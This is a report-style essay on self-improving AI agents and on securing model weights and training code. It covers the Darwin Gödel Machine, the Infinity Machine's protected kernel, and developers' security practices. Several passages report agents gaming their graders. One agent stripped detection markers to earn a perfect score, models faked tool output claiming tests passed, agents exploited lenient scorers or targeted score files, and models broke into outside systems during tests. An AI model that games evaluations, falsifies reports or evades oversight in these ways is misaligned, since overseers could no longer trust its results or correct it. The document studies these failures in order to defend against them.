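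Locking the interpreter still helps, because the interpreter determines what the lists can do. With these three operations, no list can open a file, send a message or repeat a step until some condition is met. A designer can deliberately keep an interpreter weak, and many systems that accept instructions from strangers use weak interpreters for this reason. The protection disappears if the designer adds enough operations. With conditional jumps and unlimited memory to read and write, an interpreter can run any algorithm, including another interpreter without the original's restrictions.

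### A language model as the processor

A language model with fixed weights resembles the interpreter in read-only memory, and its input text resembles the list. How much fixing the weights limits self-modification therefore depends on how strong an interpreter the model is. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that at least one model, given an external memory, can carry out any computation that an interpreter can.

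Schuurmans's standard is the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols, a head positioned over one symbol at a time, and a finite number of states. At each step, the machine looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can imitate any other Turing machine if the tape starts with the right symbols. He used a small universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1.

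He wrote a text prompt for each of the 15 states and stored the prompts in an external memory, along with the tape and the position of the head. A short Python loop connects the memory to Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights:

1. The loop fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol under the head. Each prompt begins with worked examples of how to handle assignments and "if" statements.
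2. The model receives the prompt and returns a line of text that assigns new values.
3. The loop stores these values in the memory and starts again, unless the next instruction is to halt.

If the machine is in state B and its head is at position 42, where the symbol is 0, the table's rule is to write 1, move right and go to state C. The model's output should therefore set position 42 to 1, add 1 to the head's position and select the prompt for state C. There are only 30 combinations of state and symbol, so Schuurmans could check the model's answer to every prompt that can occur. If all the answers are right, the system simulates the universal machine exactly, for any number of steps, without any change to the model's weights.

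He made sure that the computing power did not come from the loop, which only matches text patterns, copies strings and adds whole numbers. A machine with a fixed, finite memory can do each of these. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, a follow-up from 2024, nevertheless counts the loop as a weakness of the earlier result. The follow-up does without the added memory and uses the model's own output as storage, in a growing queue of text that the model reads from the front.

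Both results require unlimited storage, unlimited time and a correct answer at every step. The last condition is hard to meet, because a model that errs on average once in 10,000 steps has only about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake. Schuurmans's proof also covers only one model with one set of prompts, so it does not show that the smaller Llama on Taalas's chip could do the same.

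The construction would be a very slow way to compute. Each step takes roughly 20 tokens of output, so even at 17,000 tokens a second a model would complete about 850 steps a second, while an ordinary laptop processor carries out billions of instructions a second. If an agent's scaffold lets the model write and run Python, the model can more easily use the underlying computer directly.

The result shows that locking a system's weights does not necessarily limit it to a fixed set of procedures. This depends on the writable memory. Without it, Schuurmans notes, a deterministic model that reads at most 4,096 tokens is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. That number can be enormous, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁸³⁰⁰ possible inputs of that length. Erasing the memory after each task prevents the system from carrying a new procedure into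 the next one, which hard-wiring the weights does not do.

### What self-revision can and cannot add

If a fixed model with a memory can already run any algorithm, what does a system gain by changing its own code? Lu (2026) answers this in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* in terms of which problems a system can solve at all.

Lu considers an agent that can rewrite its problem-solving code, the code that evaluates it and the code that proposes improvements, any finite number of times. The agent can also consult resources such as a database or a teacher. Lu proves that if this process always ends in a correct answer to a yes-or-no problem, some program with access to the same resources could have solved that problem for every input without any rewriting.

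The proof uses the same idea as the toy interpreter. A fixed program can store the agent's current version as data, carry out its next step, save whatever the agent has become, and repeat. This program gives the same answers as the agent that rewrites itself, so an unchanging program can solve anything the agent can. Self-revision therefore cannot enable an agent to solve the halting problem for programs that use A, which is to determine for every such program whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no ordinary program can do this for all ordinary programs.

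Training does not get an agent past this limit either, because a finished set of weights is a finite string of numbers that a programmer could copy into an ordinary program. The theorem does assume that a program with access to A could carry out each revision. Any new information from outside has to count as part of the resources.

Lu stresses that none of this limits practical improvement. C(A) includes every problem that a program could solve given a billion years and unlimited memory, so an agent could cut the time it needs for a task from a century to a second without leaving the set. Lu's example is an agent that keeps a table of answers it has already worked out. The table can grow without limit, and the agent can answer more and more questions quickly, but it solves no problem that was beyond its original program. People who worry about self-improving AI mostly worry about gains in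 speed and skill, which the theorem does not address.

In another of Lu's examples, an agent that only forwards questions to a database can answer more questions when someone connects it to a better database, even though its code hasn't changed. A rule against code changes would not prevent this gain, so developers who want to limit what a system can do have to control its connections as well as its files.

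Lu also proves that no general procedure can take any two programs that always finish with a yes-or-no answer and produce a finite list of tests certain to reveal any difference between them. Developers therefore cannot have an automatic method that always confirms, by choosing tests, that a revised program behaves exactly like the one they approved. This result applies to arbitrary programs. Lu shows that exact checking is possible in restricted cases where somebody has already established which tests are enough.

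A small experiment in the paper compares self-revision with simpler methods. A learner had to identify a hidden rule by asking a teacher 12 questions, and Lu measured the average share of inputs whose answers were already certain during the questioning. After the frequencies of the inputs changed, a learner with a fixed questioning program averaged 9%, and one that kept revising its program averaged 50%. A standard greedy method, which picks the question that looks best on the current sample, reached 53% and examined about one sixty-fifth as many samples as the self-revising learner. The learners were simple symbolic programs, so the comparison does not show how well a language model would do when it rewrites its own scaffold.

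## Research agents that rewrite their own source code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Infinity Machine

Lu's theorem doesn't establish how much skill an agent can gain in practice by rewriting its own code. Two research systems have tried this with language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) lets a programming agent edit its own scaffold's source code. The Infinity Machine (October 2026) splits its source code into a part the agent can edit and a part it can neither read nor write. Both keep the language model's weights fixed, so any self-improvement has to come from the scaffold.

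The first system takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice because the value of an edit depends on the model and the task. For example, a tool for running tests might help one model but confuse another. They therefore try each edit and measure the result.

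Gödel Agent, a system from 2024, was already a single program that both solved tasks and rewrote itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine adds an archive of earlier agents, so the search can return to an older version when an edit goes wrong, and people can trace how each agent came about.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The first agent in the archive is deliberately simple. It consists of a language model and two tools, one that runs commands and one that views, creates and overwrites files. Each cycle then has five steps:

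1. **Choose a parent.** The program draws an agent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chance and a large number of existing children lowers it, but no agent's chance is zero.
2. **Propose an edit.** The parent analyses the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one feature to add.
3. **Write the edit.** The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code. The result is a new agent, the child.
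4. **Test the child.** The child first gets 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all. If it passes, it gets 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. **Store the child.** It enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scores lower than its parent. The program discards the rest.

Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, gives a formula for a selection rule of this kind:

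weight = σ(10 × (s − s̄)) / (1 + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here s is the candidate's score between 0 and 1, s̄ is the average of the three best scores, and c is the number of children. A candidate that matches the top-three average and already has four children gets a weight of 0.5 / 5 = 0.10. One that scores 0.2 lower but has no children gets 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to pick the weaker one. Weaker candidates can lead to better agents later. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

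The original file tool could only overwrite whole files, so to change one line in a 500-line file, the model had to write out all 500 lines and might damage any of them. In one edit, a parent agent gave its child a command that replaces an old passage with a new one and returns an error unless the old passage occurs exactly once in the file. Many later agents descended from this child. Other edits made an agent attempt a task several times and then call a language model again to pick the best attempt.

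The agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. They also could not edit the models' weights, because the models ran on their developers' computers and the scaffold accessed them over the network. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a time limit and restricted network access.

### How much the new scaffolds added

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains smaller exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best later one solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot set, the first agent solved 14.2% and the best one 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

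With 200 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a gain of 30 points. However, picking the best of many agents by their scores on the same tasks somewhat inflates the final score.

In a comparison run, the original agent, rather than the improved ones, wrote every edit. Scores rose at first and then levelled off well below the full system's. This suggests that agents that became better programmers also wrote better edits, which would count as recursive self-improvement in Yampolskiy's sense, at least on a small scale.

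The researchers also put other language models into the original scaffold and the best evolved one, and tested them on SWE-bench:

| Language model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used during the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

In the table, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor in the original scaffold left the score almost unchanged, at 19.0%, while keeping the old weights and replacing the scaffold raised it to 50.0%. The comparison favours the new scaffold because the original was so bare that even a better model could do little with it. A team that started from a well-designed scaffold would have had less to gain. Still, the agent more than doubled its score without access to its weights.

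*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gain. Its agents base each edit on more evidence, such as one agent's attempts at several tasks or two agents' attempts at the same one. Changes to the scaffold alone raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with about 35 billion weights, from 50.8% to 93.3%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same scaffold reached 96.9%. Part of the gain may be specific to Polyglot, because failures on its tasks also guided the edits.

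### An agent that removed the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes stopped using its tools and wrote text that looked like a tool's output. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, although it had not run any.

To detect this, the scaffold added special markers to its record of every real tool call. A checking function then searched the model's own text for these markers, since any found there had to be imitations. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for producing no imitations and one for using real tools in every call to the model. The researchers hid the checking function from the agents during self-modification and told them not to change the markers.

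Over 150 cycles, one agent reached 1.67 without bypassing the check. Edits in its lineage had improved the record of tool calls and tried various remedies, such as deleting invented tool output from the text. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. In the second edit, its parent removed the markers and recorded tool calls in a different format. The check then found nothing to penalise and gave full marks, although the model's fault remained.

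Judged by score alone, this agent would have won. The archive had stored its edit, which showed what had happened. Even there, the change was easy to miss because the code comment described it as a switch to a structured format, a common and harmless change.

Hiding the check helped somewhat, since the researchers saw this kind of cheating more often when agents could read the checking functions. Hiding it wasn't enough here because the check depended on evidence produced by code the agent could edit. To separate a grader from the agent it grades, developers have to protect everything between the agent's behaviour and the final score, including the logs.

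Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents. But in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) later had a language model examine the published edits from the main runs, and it flagged at least one case of tampering in 63.1% of the iterations. The final best agents carried an average of 3.5 flagged edits, some of which dated from the first ten iterations. About 30% of the cases concerned the recording of results, the same part of the system that the marker edit had changed.

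These figures probably overstate cheating. Wang and colleagues define tampering without regard to intent or to whether the agent gained from it, so careless record-keeping counts. Their auditor, GPT 5.6 Luna, also made mistakes. In a test with planted edits, it caught 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance (1 − 0.937¹⁰) of at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors. The harmless edits in the test resembled tampering, so the rate for ordinary edits may be lower. The persistence of flagged edits is more worrying than the percentage flagged, because it means that selection by score did not remove them.

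### A kernel and a genome

Zhang, Hu and colleagues had suggested exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate and halt the rest. Ganesan, an independent researcher, built the Infinity Machine to work on research problems whose answers a program can check. It has a similar unmodifiable part, which Ganesan calls the kernel, containing the scorers, the archive, the spending limits and the program that accepts or rejects edits.

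The editable part, called the genome, contains the agents' prompts and tools, a list of lessons from earlier runs, and the instructions for the agent that proposes edits. Ganesan's rule is that anything an agent might have a legitimate reason to change should go in the genome, and anything that would let it change its own grade should go in the kernel.

Every agent runs in a fresh sandbox with its own file system, and the network is off by default. A folder is visible inside the sandbox only if the kernel mounts it (attaches it to that file system). The kernel mounts the genome and the public part of the task. It never mounts the scorers, the private test data, the credentials or its own code.

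This is stricter than an ordinary file permission, which leaves the file in the sandbox, where a mistake in the settings can expose it. An unmounted file has no path inside the sandbox, so an agent would have to break out of the sandbox to reach it.

Agents get a checker for trying out ideas. Tampering with it would not raise their scores, because the kernel runs its own scorer in a separate sandbox and does not use any score an agent reports. The kernel also records the agents' tool calls itself, which removes the weakness that the marker edit exploited.

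Some tasks also have hidden test data. In one, agents write a program that finds short routes through a set of cities. They practise on public examples, and the kernel grades the program on hidden ones. Tasks with an exact check, such as counting the gates in a circuit, use the same check for the public and private scores.

*Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a test in which a self-editing agent was deliberately run without such barriers, lacking both the container that normally isolates each evaluation and the step that restores protected files. The agent immediately targeted the file that computes the scores, and the run then reported 100% on every measure.

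An agent could tamper with more than score files. If a system checks software by mathematical proof, the agent could weaken the statement it has to prove or add a convenient assumption, and the proof would still pass. *L3M* (2026) therefore recommends that someone other than the optimiser hold the specification and the criteria for judging it.

### One edit at the gate

To change the Infinity Machine's genome, an edit has to pass these steps:

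1. An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 reads the records of recent runs and proposes one edit, along with a prediction of which failures it will fix.
2. The kernel rejects the edit if it changes more than 12 files, touches anything outside the genome, or alters a kernel file by even one byte.
3. The kernel runs the edited version on two sets of small programming tasks, one of them held out. Neither average may fall by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cost may not exceed 1.5 times that of the current version.
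4. If the gain is larger than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit until a person has reviewed it, since such a jump may be a sign of cheating.

Ganesan reports the result for one edit, which came from a process that draws lessons from past runs. The edit added four pieces of advice to the genome, such as running a one-minute trial before committing to a long search. The average score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on the first set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the held-out set. The kernel rejected the edit because the cost rose from $2.72 to $5.50, a factor of 2.02. Ganesan thinks the gain is within the noise because he ran each task only once.

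He reports no case in which the kernel rejected an edit for touching its files or held one for review, so there is no record of how the two rules aimed most directly at tampering work in practice.

The review rule could not have applied to these tasks. The maximum score is 1, and the current version already averaged 0.927 on the first set and 1.000 on the second, so no edit could have raised either average by more than 0.073. The largest possible gain on a single task was 0.22, which would require the current version to have scored 1 on two of the first set's three tasks and 0.78 on the third. A threshold for suspicious gains is useful only if the current version scores low enough that a cheating version's gain could exceed the threshold.

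### What the agents achieved with the original genome

Over six days in October 2026, Ganesan applied the system to 14 problems at a cost of about $180 in model usage. He reports four advances on catalogued open problems in quantum information. In one, an agent found a 44-gate circuit that prepares a particular error-protected quantum state in six layers of gates, while the best published 44-gate circuit needed eight.

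On a standard test in which a compiler fits quantum programs to a chip, the agents' method added 12,087 gates, compared with 68,559 for the original 2018 method. The new method was often much slower to run, so Ganesan does not present this as a fair comparison of algorithms.

Of 104 recorded runs on these problems, 39 beat the solution they started from, 58 matched it, 2 did worse and 5 produced nothing valid. All the results came from the original genome. Ganesan concludes that he has no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems.

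The contrast with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain does not show that the partition prevents improvement, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues started from a bare scaffold and tested 80 edits, whereas Ganesan started from a capable scaffold and tested one. *Self-Harness* (2026) offers better evidence on this point. Its agent may edit only declared parts of its scaffold, while the model, evaluator and test procedure stay fixed, yet scores rose in all nine combinations of models and benchmarks.

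A fixed grader is therefore compatible with self-improvement and may even help it, because a score that an agent can falsify does not reliably distinguish good edits from bad ones.

### Gaming a scorer without touching it

Agents in the Infinity Machine gained credit from faulty scoring rules four times, each time without altering a scorer or reading private data. Ganesan also saw no attempts to escape a sandbox, but he did not search the logs systematically for them.

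One task was to build the smallest neural network that can add two ten-digit numbers, measured by the number of weights. An agent took a network with five weights, wrote four of them into the program text as constants, and presented the result as a network with one weight. The network computed the same sums as before, but its score improved because the scorer counted only numbers stored as weights, not those written into the code. A stricter scorer, which also counts constants used as weights, counted five.

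In another task, agents searched telescope data for planets, which slightly dim a star when they pass in front of it. The first scorer accepted dips in brightness of 500% to 1,200%, although nothing can block more than 100% of a star's light. After Ganesan added physical limits, an agent noted that the new rules did not cap credit for dips seen only once, and submitted 240 of them.

Hidden data gave little protection against lenient scoring in this case. Under the first scorer, the agents' catalogue earned 94.5 points on the public data and 77.5 on the hidden data. When Ganesan scored the same catalogue again under stricter rules, it earned 30.5 and 21.75. Hidden data can expose a solution that works only on the examples an agent has seen, but a scoring rule that is too lenient on public data is usually too lenient on hidden data as well.

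In two of the four incidents, the agent described the loophole in its notes or final message before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. He calls reading such notes a low-effort way to detect gaming. This works only as long as agents keep candid notes, and they might stop if developers penalised them for what the notes reveal.

In a later mode of the system, an agent instead of a human picks a research problem and writes the scorer for it. The kernel tests the scorer on cases with known answers, and a second agent tries to fool it. At the end, another agent checks the best solution without seeing the scorer. This mode separates the agents' roles as well as the files.

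The auditing agent caught one serious error across three runs. The first agent had given 215 as the record for a problem in coding theory, but the auditing agent found a public solution with 223. Without that check, the system could have copied a known answer and reported it as a discovery. All three runs tied existing records.

The checks missed another error because they tested whether the scorer accepted the right solutions, but not whether it ranked them in the right order. The problem was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record is 180. The agent that wrote the scorer entered the two ends of the scale in the wrong order, so solutions with more comparisons scored higher. The record scored 0.455, while a record-breaking solution with 179 comparisons would have scored 0.364. The system would have ranked that solution below the record and left it out of its report.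 No agent found such a solution, so the mistake did not affect the outcome.

### What the partition protects

The kernel protects the grading and the limits on spending and access. An agent cannot raise its score by rewriting the scorer, see the private test data or remove its budget. It also cannot get an edit to these parts accepted, as long as the sandbox and the kernel's checks work.

Ganesan deliberately leaves the scaffold open. The agent that proposes edits can read the whole genome and propose changes to any of it, including its own instructions. Turchin wanted to withhold this kind of access, whereas Ganesan wants the system to improve and tries to ensure that the improvement is real. A developer who used Ganesan's partition to guard against rapid self-improvement would be relying on the spending limits and on the people who review large gains, since nothing else in the design restricts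 how capable the scaffold can become.

A reliable grader could still affect what kind of agent emerges. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes AIDE², a system in which one score guides a research agent's work and a second, which the agent never sees, determines which versions of the agent are kept. The researchers tested for gaming on 38 programming problems of a kind not used in the selection. The first agent gamed the score on 55% of them, a later version on 39% and the last on 32%, compared with 39% for an agent designed by people.

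The drop from 55% to 32% is a drop from 21 problems to 12, which is probably more than chance. The lead over the human design is three problems and could easily be luck. The last version still cheated on almost a third of the problems, and the researchers could not identify which edits had caused the drop.

The partition also does not cover changes that people make. Each run of the Infinity Machine receives a named strategy from a list in the kernel. When the agents made no progress on one of the quantum problems, Ganesan rewrote the list of strategies for mathematics by hand, and the next session produced one of the four advances. Between sessions he also updated the notes on what the agents had already tried. These updates were the main way to carry lessons from one session to the next. He says such changes were decisive for several of the results. Yampolskiy would class them as indirect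 improvement.

Ganesan wrote the kernel with help from Claude, which he used as a coding assistant for the scaffold and the scorers. The agents inside the sandboxes were also Claude models, but the sandbox kept them away from the kernel's source code.

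## How AI developers store weights and training code while AI writes the code

Ganesan's agents did not need to see the kernel's source code to do their work. But at the companies that build the largest language models, the models now write much of the code that trains and runs them. These companies guard their weights closely, but most of the published guidance on protecting weights is about theft by humans.

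### RAND's levels for protecting weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND described how developers could stop people from stealing weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, including cracking passwords, bribing employees and breaking into a data centre with weapons. They also defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

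| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff computers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
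| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

Extra copies of the weights undermine all of these protections, because a thief needs only one. RAND therefore treats gathering the copies into a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other measures. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, says that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, which would fail SL2.

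In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, sets out requirements for SL5, but this does not mean that any data centre meets them.

Weights are easier to protect than code, partly because they are so large. Suppose a data centre's outgoing connection carries at most 1 megabyte a second. Copying 1 terabyte of weights would take about 11.6 days at full capacity, while copying 10 megabytes of training code would take ten seconds. Some of the experts thought limits on outgoing bandwidth were very useful and had almost no side effects, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely hamper legitimate work.

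More people also need access to a model's architecture than to its weights. RAND points out that many researchers and engineers have to know the architecture, and that an engineer can memorize it and leave the building with it. Most people who use the weights never need to read the file. In a later report, RAND reaches a similar conclusion about algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI progress, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise.

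The 2024 report covers only the theft of weights. It does not address the secrecy of source code and training data, or the integrity of the model, meaning protection against unauthorised changes. Some of its measures would also make tampering harder, but a developer could reach a high security level in the report and an insider could still alter its training code.

### What developers state about their own security

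Selling access to a model over a network is the oldest barrier. Customers send and receive text without receiving the model's files. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a statement, apparently OpenAI's, that this keeps weights and source code under the company's control. It does not restrict employees or AI agents that work inside the company.

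Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard goes further by limiting outgoing data and requiring two people to approve access to weights. One stolen password, or one employee acting alone, should therefore not be enough to gain access. The two-person rule would also stop an agent that controls a single account, but not one that can persuade or impersonate a second approver.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that Anthropic began in April 2026. The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access (permission that is always on) to systems containing weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. About 150 product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy work.

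The cut in automated accounts matters most for self-modification, because an agent can open anything its account has access to. An agent running under an engineer's account may inherit permissions that the engineer needed for another task. Anthropic does not state how many accounts still have standing access.

The August post also lists Anthropic's own models as a threat, since they might hack their way out of the company's systems. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a broader security goal than RAND's report, covering sabotage and manipulation of models as well as theft.

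### The EU clause on models as insiders

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) requires companies that sign it to guard against "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. Appendix 4.4 treats a developer's models, like its staff, as possible insider threats.

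Point 3 of the appendix calls for sandboxing models to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, and point 4 calls for checking training data for tampering to reduce the risk of sabotage.

Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 contain much more detailed rules for unreleased weights ("parameters" in the code). Developers have to keep a register of every place they store these weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. They also have to authorise each person and program with access, and check those authorisations at least every six months.

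The code of practice has no comparable list for training code. The general promise to prevent sabotage by models could reasonably cover an agent that inserts a harmful line into a training program, but the only specific measure against sabotage concerns data. Where models help to develop other models, the code of practice mainly requires disclosure. Measure 7.1 requires developers to tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model in developing, overseeing or evaluating models, and Measure 7.3 requires a high-level account of how they plan to use AI to develop the model further over the next six months.

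The security rules do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead, but less sense for sabotage, because a weaker model working as a coding agent could still damage a stronger model's training code. The developer would have to catch such damage under its duties for the stronger model.

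The Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026.

Treating a model as an insider is a newer idea than most of these measures. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) argues that conventional cyber security is necessary to defend AI systems against outside attacks but cannot solve the problem of AI insiders. It draws instead on the methods organisations use to manage untrustworthy staff. Like such an employee, a coding agent has a job that gives it a legitimate reason to open sensitive files.

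### How much of the code and research Claude does

Turchin advises developers not to use an AI as a programmer. He reasons that an AI specialised in coding, and especially in designing other AI systems, is better prepared to improve itself, and that the ability to write code is almost a necessary condition for self-improvement. His advice concerns an AI's skills as much as its access to code, so a company that kept its models away from its own code but sold them as coding assistants would still have trained them in the skill that worries him.

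AI developers have let AI systems write their source code rather than keeping the two separate. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that the company merged into production (accepted into the shared version of the code) in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts only lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

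The share of lines written by AI is a poor measure of AI's influence, because a hundred lines of routine tests count as much as a hundred lines that determine how a model learns. Anthropic gives no separate figure for training code.

The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Its August risk report put the effect on research much lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

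In September 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" is a level on Anthropic's own scale and includes work that people still supervise. Anthropic used its own models to assign the ratings. All of these figures are self-reported, and the company sells Claude as a coding tool.

One of Anthropic's tests gives some idea of Claude's research judgement. The company asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had led a session off course. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the answers in both tests.

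### Closed weights and open training code

A language model can write code just as well without access to its weights file. Developers can therefore let the program that runs the model read the file and deny access to every account that an agent uses. Some tasks, such as helping to compress or fine-tune a model, do involve the weights, but the agent can ask a separate service to carry out the operation without seeing the weights itself.

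Training code is different, because an agent cannot fix a bug in a file it cannot read. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time and found the debugging option that caused the crashes in about two hours. Anthropic would normally expect this to take two or three days.

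Anthropic also tests every new model on training code. It gives the model a program that trains a small network and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These gains depend on how slow the original program was, so a full training run would not speed up by anything close to 52 times.

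Blocking a model's access to its weights prevents it from copying itself or overwriting them, but the model can still influence its successor's weights through the training program, which has write access to them and which the model may edit. In Karpathy's file, for example, one line sets the number of training steps to 1,000. An agent allowed to edit only that file could change the number to 2,000, and the next run would produce different weights without the agent opening them. Yampolskiy would call this indirect improvement if people approve the change and start the run.

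### What review, signed builds and permission to train still separate

An edit to training code has several steps to go through before it affects any weights. In a well-run company, they look roughly like this:

1. An agent writes the edit in its own copy of the code.
2. Reviewers read it, and someone with permission merges it.
3. A build service packages the merged code for the cluster and signs the package.
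4. Someone with permission to use the cluster starts a training run.
5. The training program writes the new weights to a protected store.

The developer can give the agent the first step and withhold the rest.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before anyone can merge it. In a retrospective check, the company found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful against accidental mistakes by good engineers, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of the bugs. Deliberate sabotage would probably be harder to spot, and if Claude both writes and reviews a change, it may miss the same flaw both times.

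Human reviewers are more independent than AI reviewers, but the amount of code is outgrowing the time they have to review it. If an engineer needed one hour to review a day's code in 2024, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take a full working day. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck.

Signed builds protect the code after review. RAND's SL4 requires all software to meet Level 3 of SLSA, a standard for recording where a program came from. The build service computes a short fingerprint of the finished package and signs it with a secret key that the code being built cannot reach. The cluster refuses any package whose fingerprint does not match the signed one. If someone changes the shop's fee by overwriting `32` with `3C` in the executable, the fingerprint changes and the program will not run. But if someone changes 50 to 60 in the source code and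 a reviewer approves it, the service will sign the new version. The signature shows only that the program came from the approved source, so the reviewer still has to judge whether that source is safe.

Requiring permission to start a training run gives people another chance to stop a bad edit and controls access to the computing power a successor would need. In April 2026, Anthropic used this kind of control on its reinforcement-learning environments, the programs that set a model tasks during training and score its attempts. It froze changes to the environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them as faulty, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before it could enter another training run.

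The same episode shows how such a control weakens. Before the freeze, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Companies also grant exceptions. For example, the agent that repaired the crashing training jobs had access to the cluster because an urgent problem required it.

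### Why developers accept the exposure

Developers defend letting AI write their code mainly by pointing to how much useful work it does. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic also uses its models to improve security by searching for weaknesses in the sandboxes that are supposed to contain them.

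Competition is another reason. Anthropic says that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but that a company pausing alone would mostly change who is in the lead. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The same argument applies to Turchin's advice, since a company that stopped using AI to write code would fall behind those that continued.

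Developers can also argue that the risk is still low. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" in its August risk report, although rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less sure of this than before, because its best tests had become too easy for the models and were no longer informative.

This case depends on noticing when a model is untrustworthy. After its models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. The company's earlier *When AI builds itself* describes a future in which rare misalignment compounds as models build their successors.

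The need for speed also doesn't justify giving AI the same access to every file. A developer could let models write most of its code and reserve a small part for people, such as the code that scores models, monitors agents and controls access to weights. Suppose AI makes programming four times as fast, and people keep 5% of the work at the old speed. The whole job then takes 0.05 + 0.95/4 = 0.2875 of the original time, so it still goes about 3.5 times as fast. The reserved code would be much like Ganesan's kernel, except that he wrote the kernel with Claude and no model would write any of this code.

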